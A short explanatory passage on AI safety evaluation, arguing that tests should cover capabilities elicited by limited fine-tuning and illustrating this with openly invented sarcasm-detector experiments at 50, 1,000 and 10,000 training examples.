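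Safety evaluations may need to cover what a model can do after some fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that it is particularly hard to establish that a capability is absent, and that prompting and fine-tuning can make an assessment more reliable. Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further, and Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability. An evaluator could therefore set a limit on the number of training examples and test what the model can detect after fine-tuning within that limit. In the invented experiments, only the network that already has a sarcasm detector passes with a limit of 50 examples. At 1,000 examples, the network that has to build the detector also passes, and at 10,000 so does the network that started with random weights.
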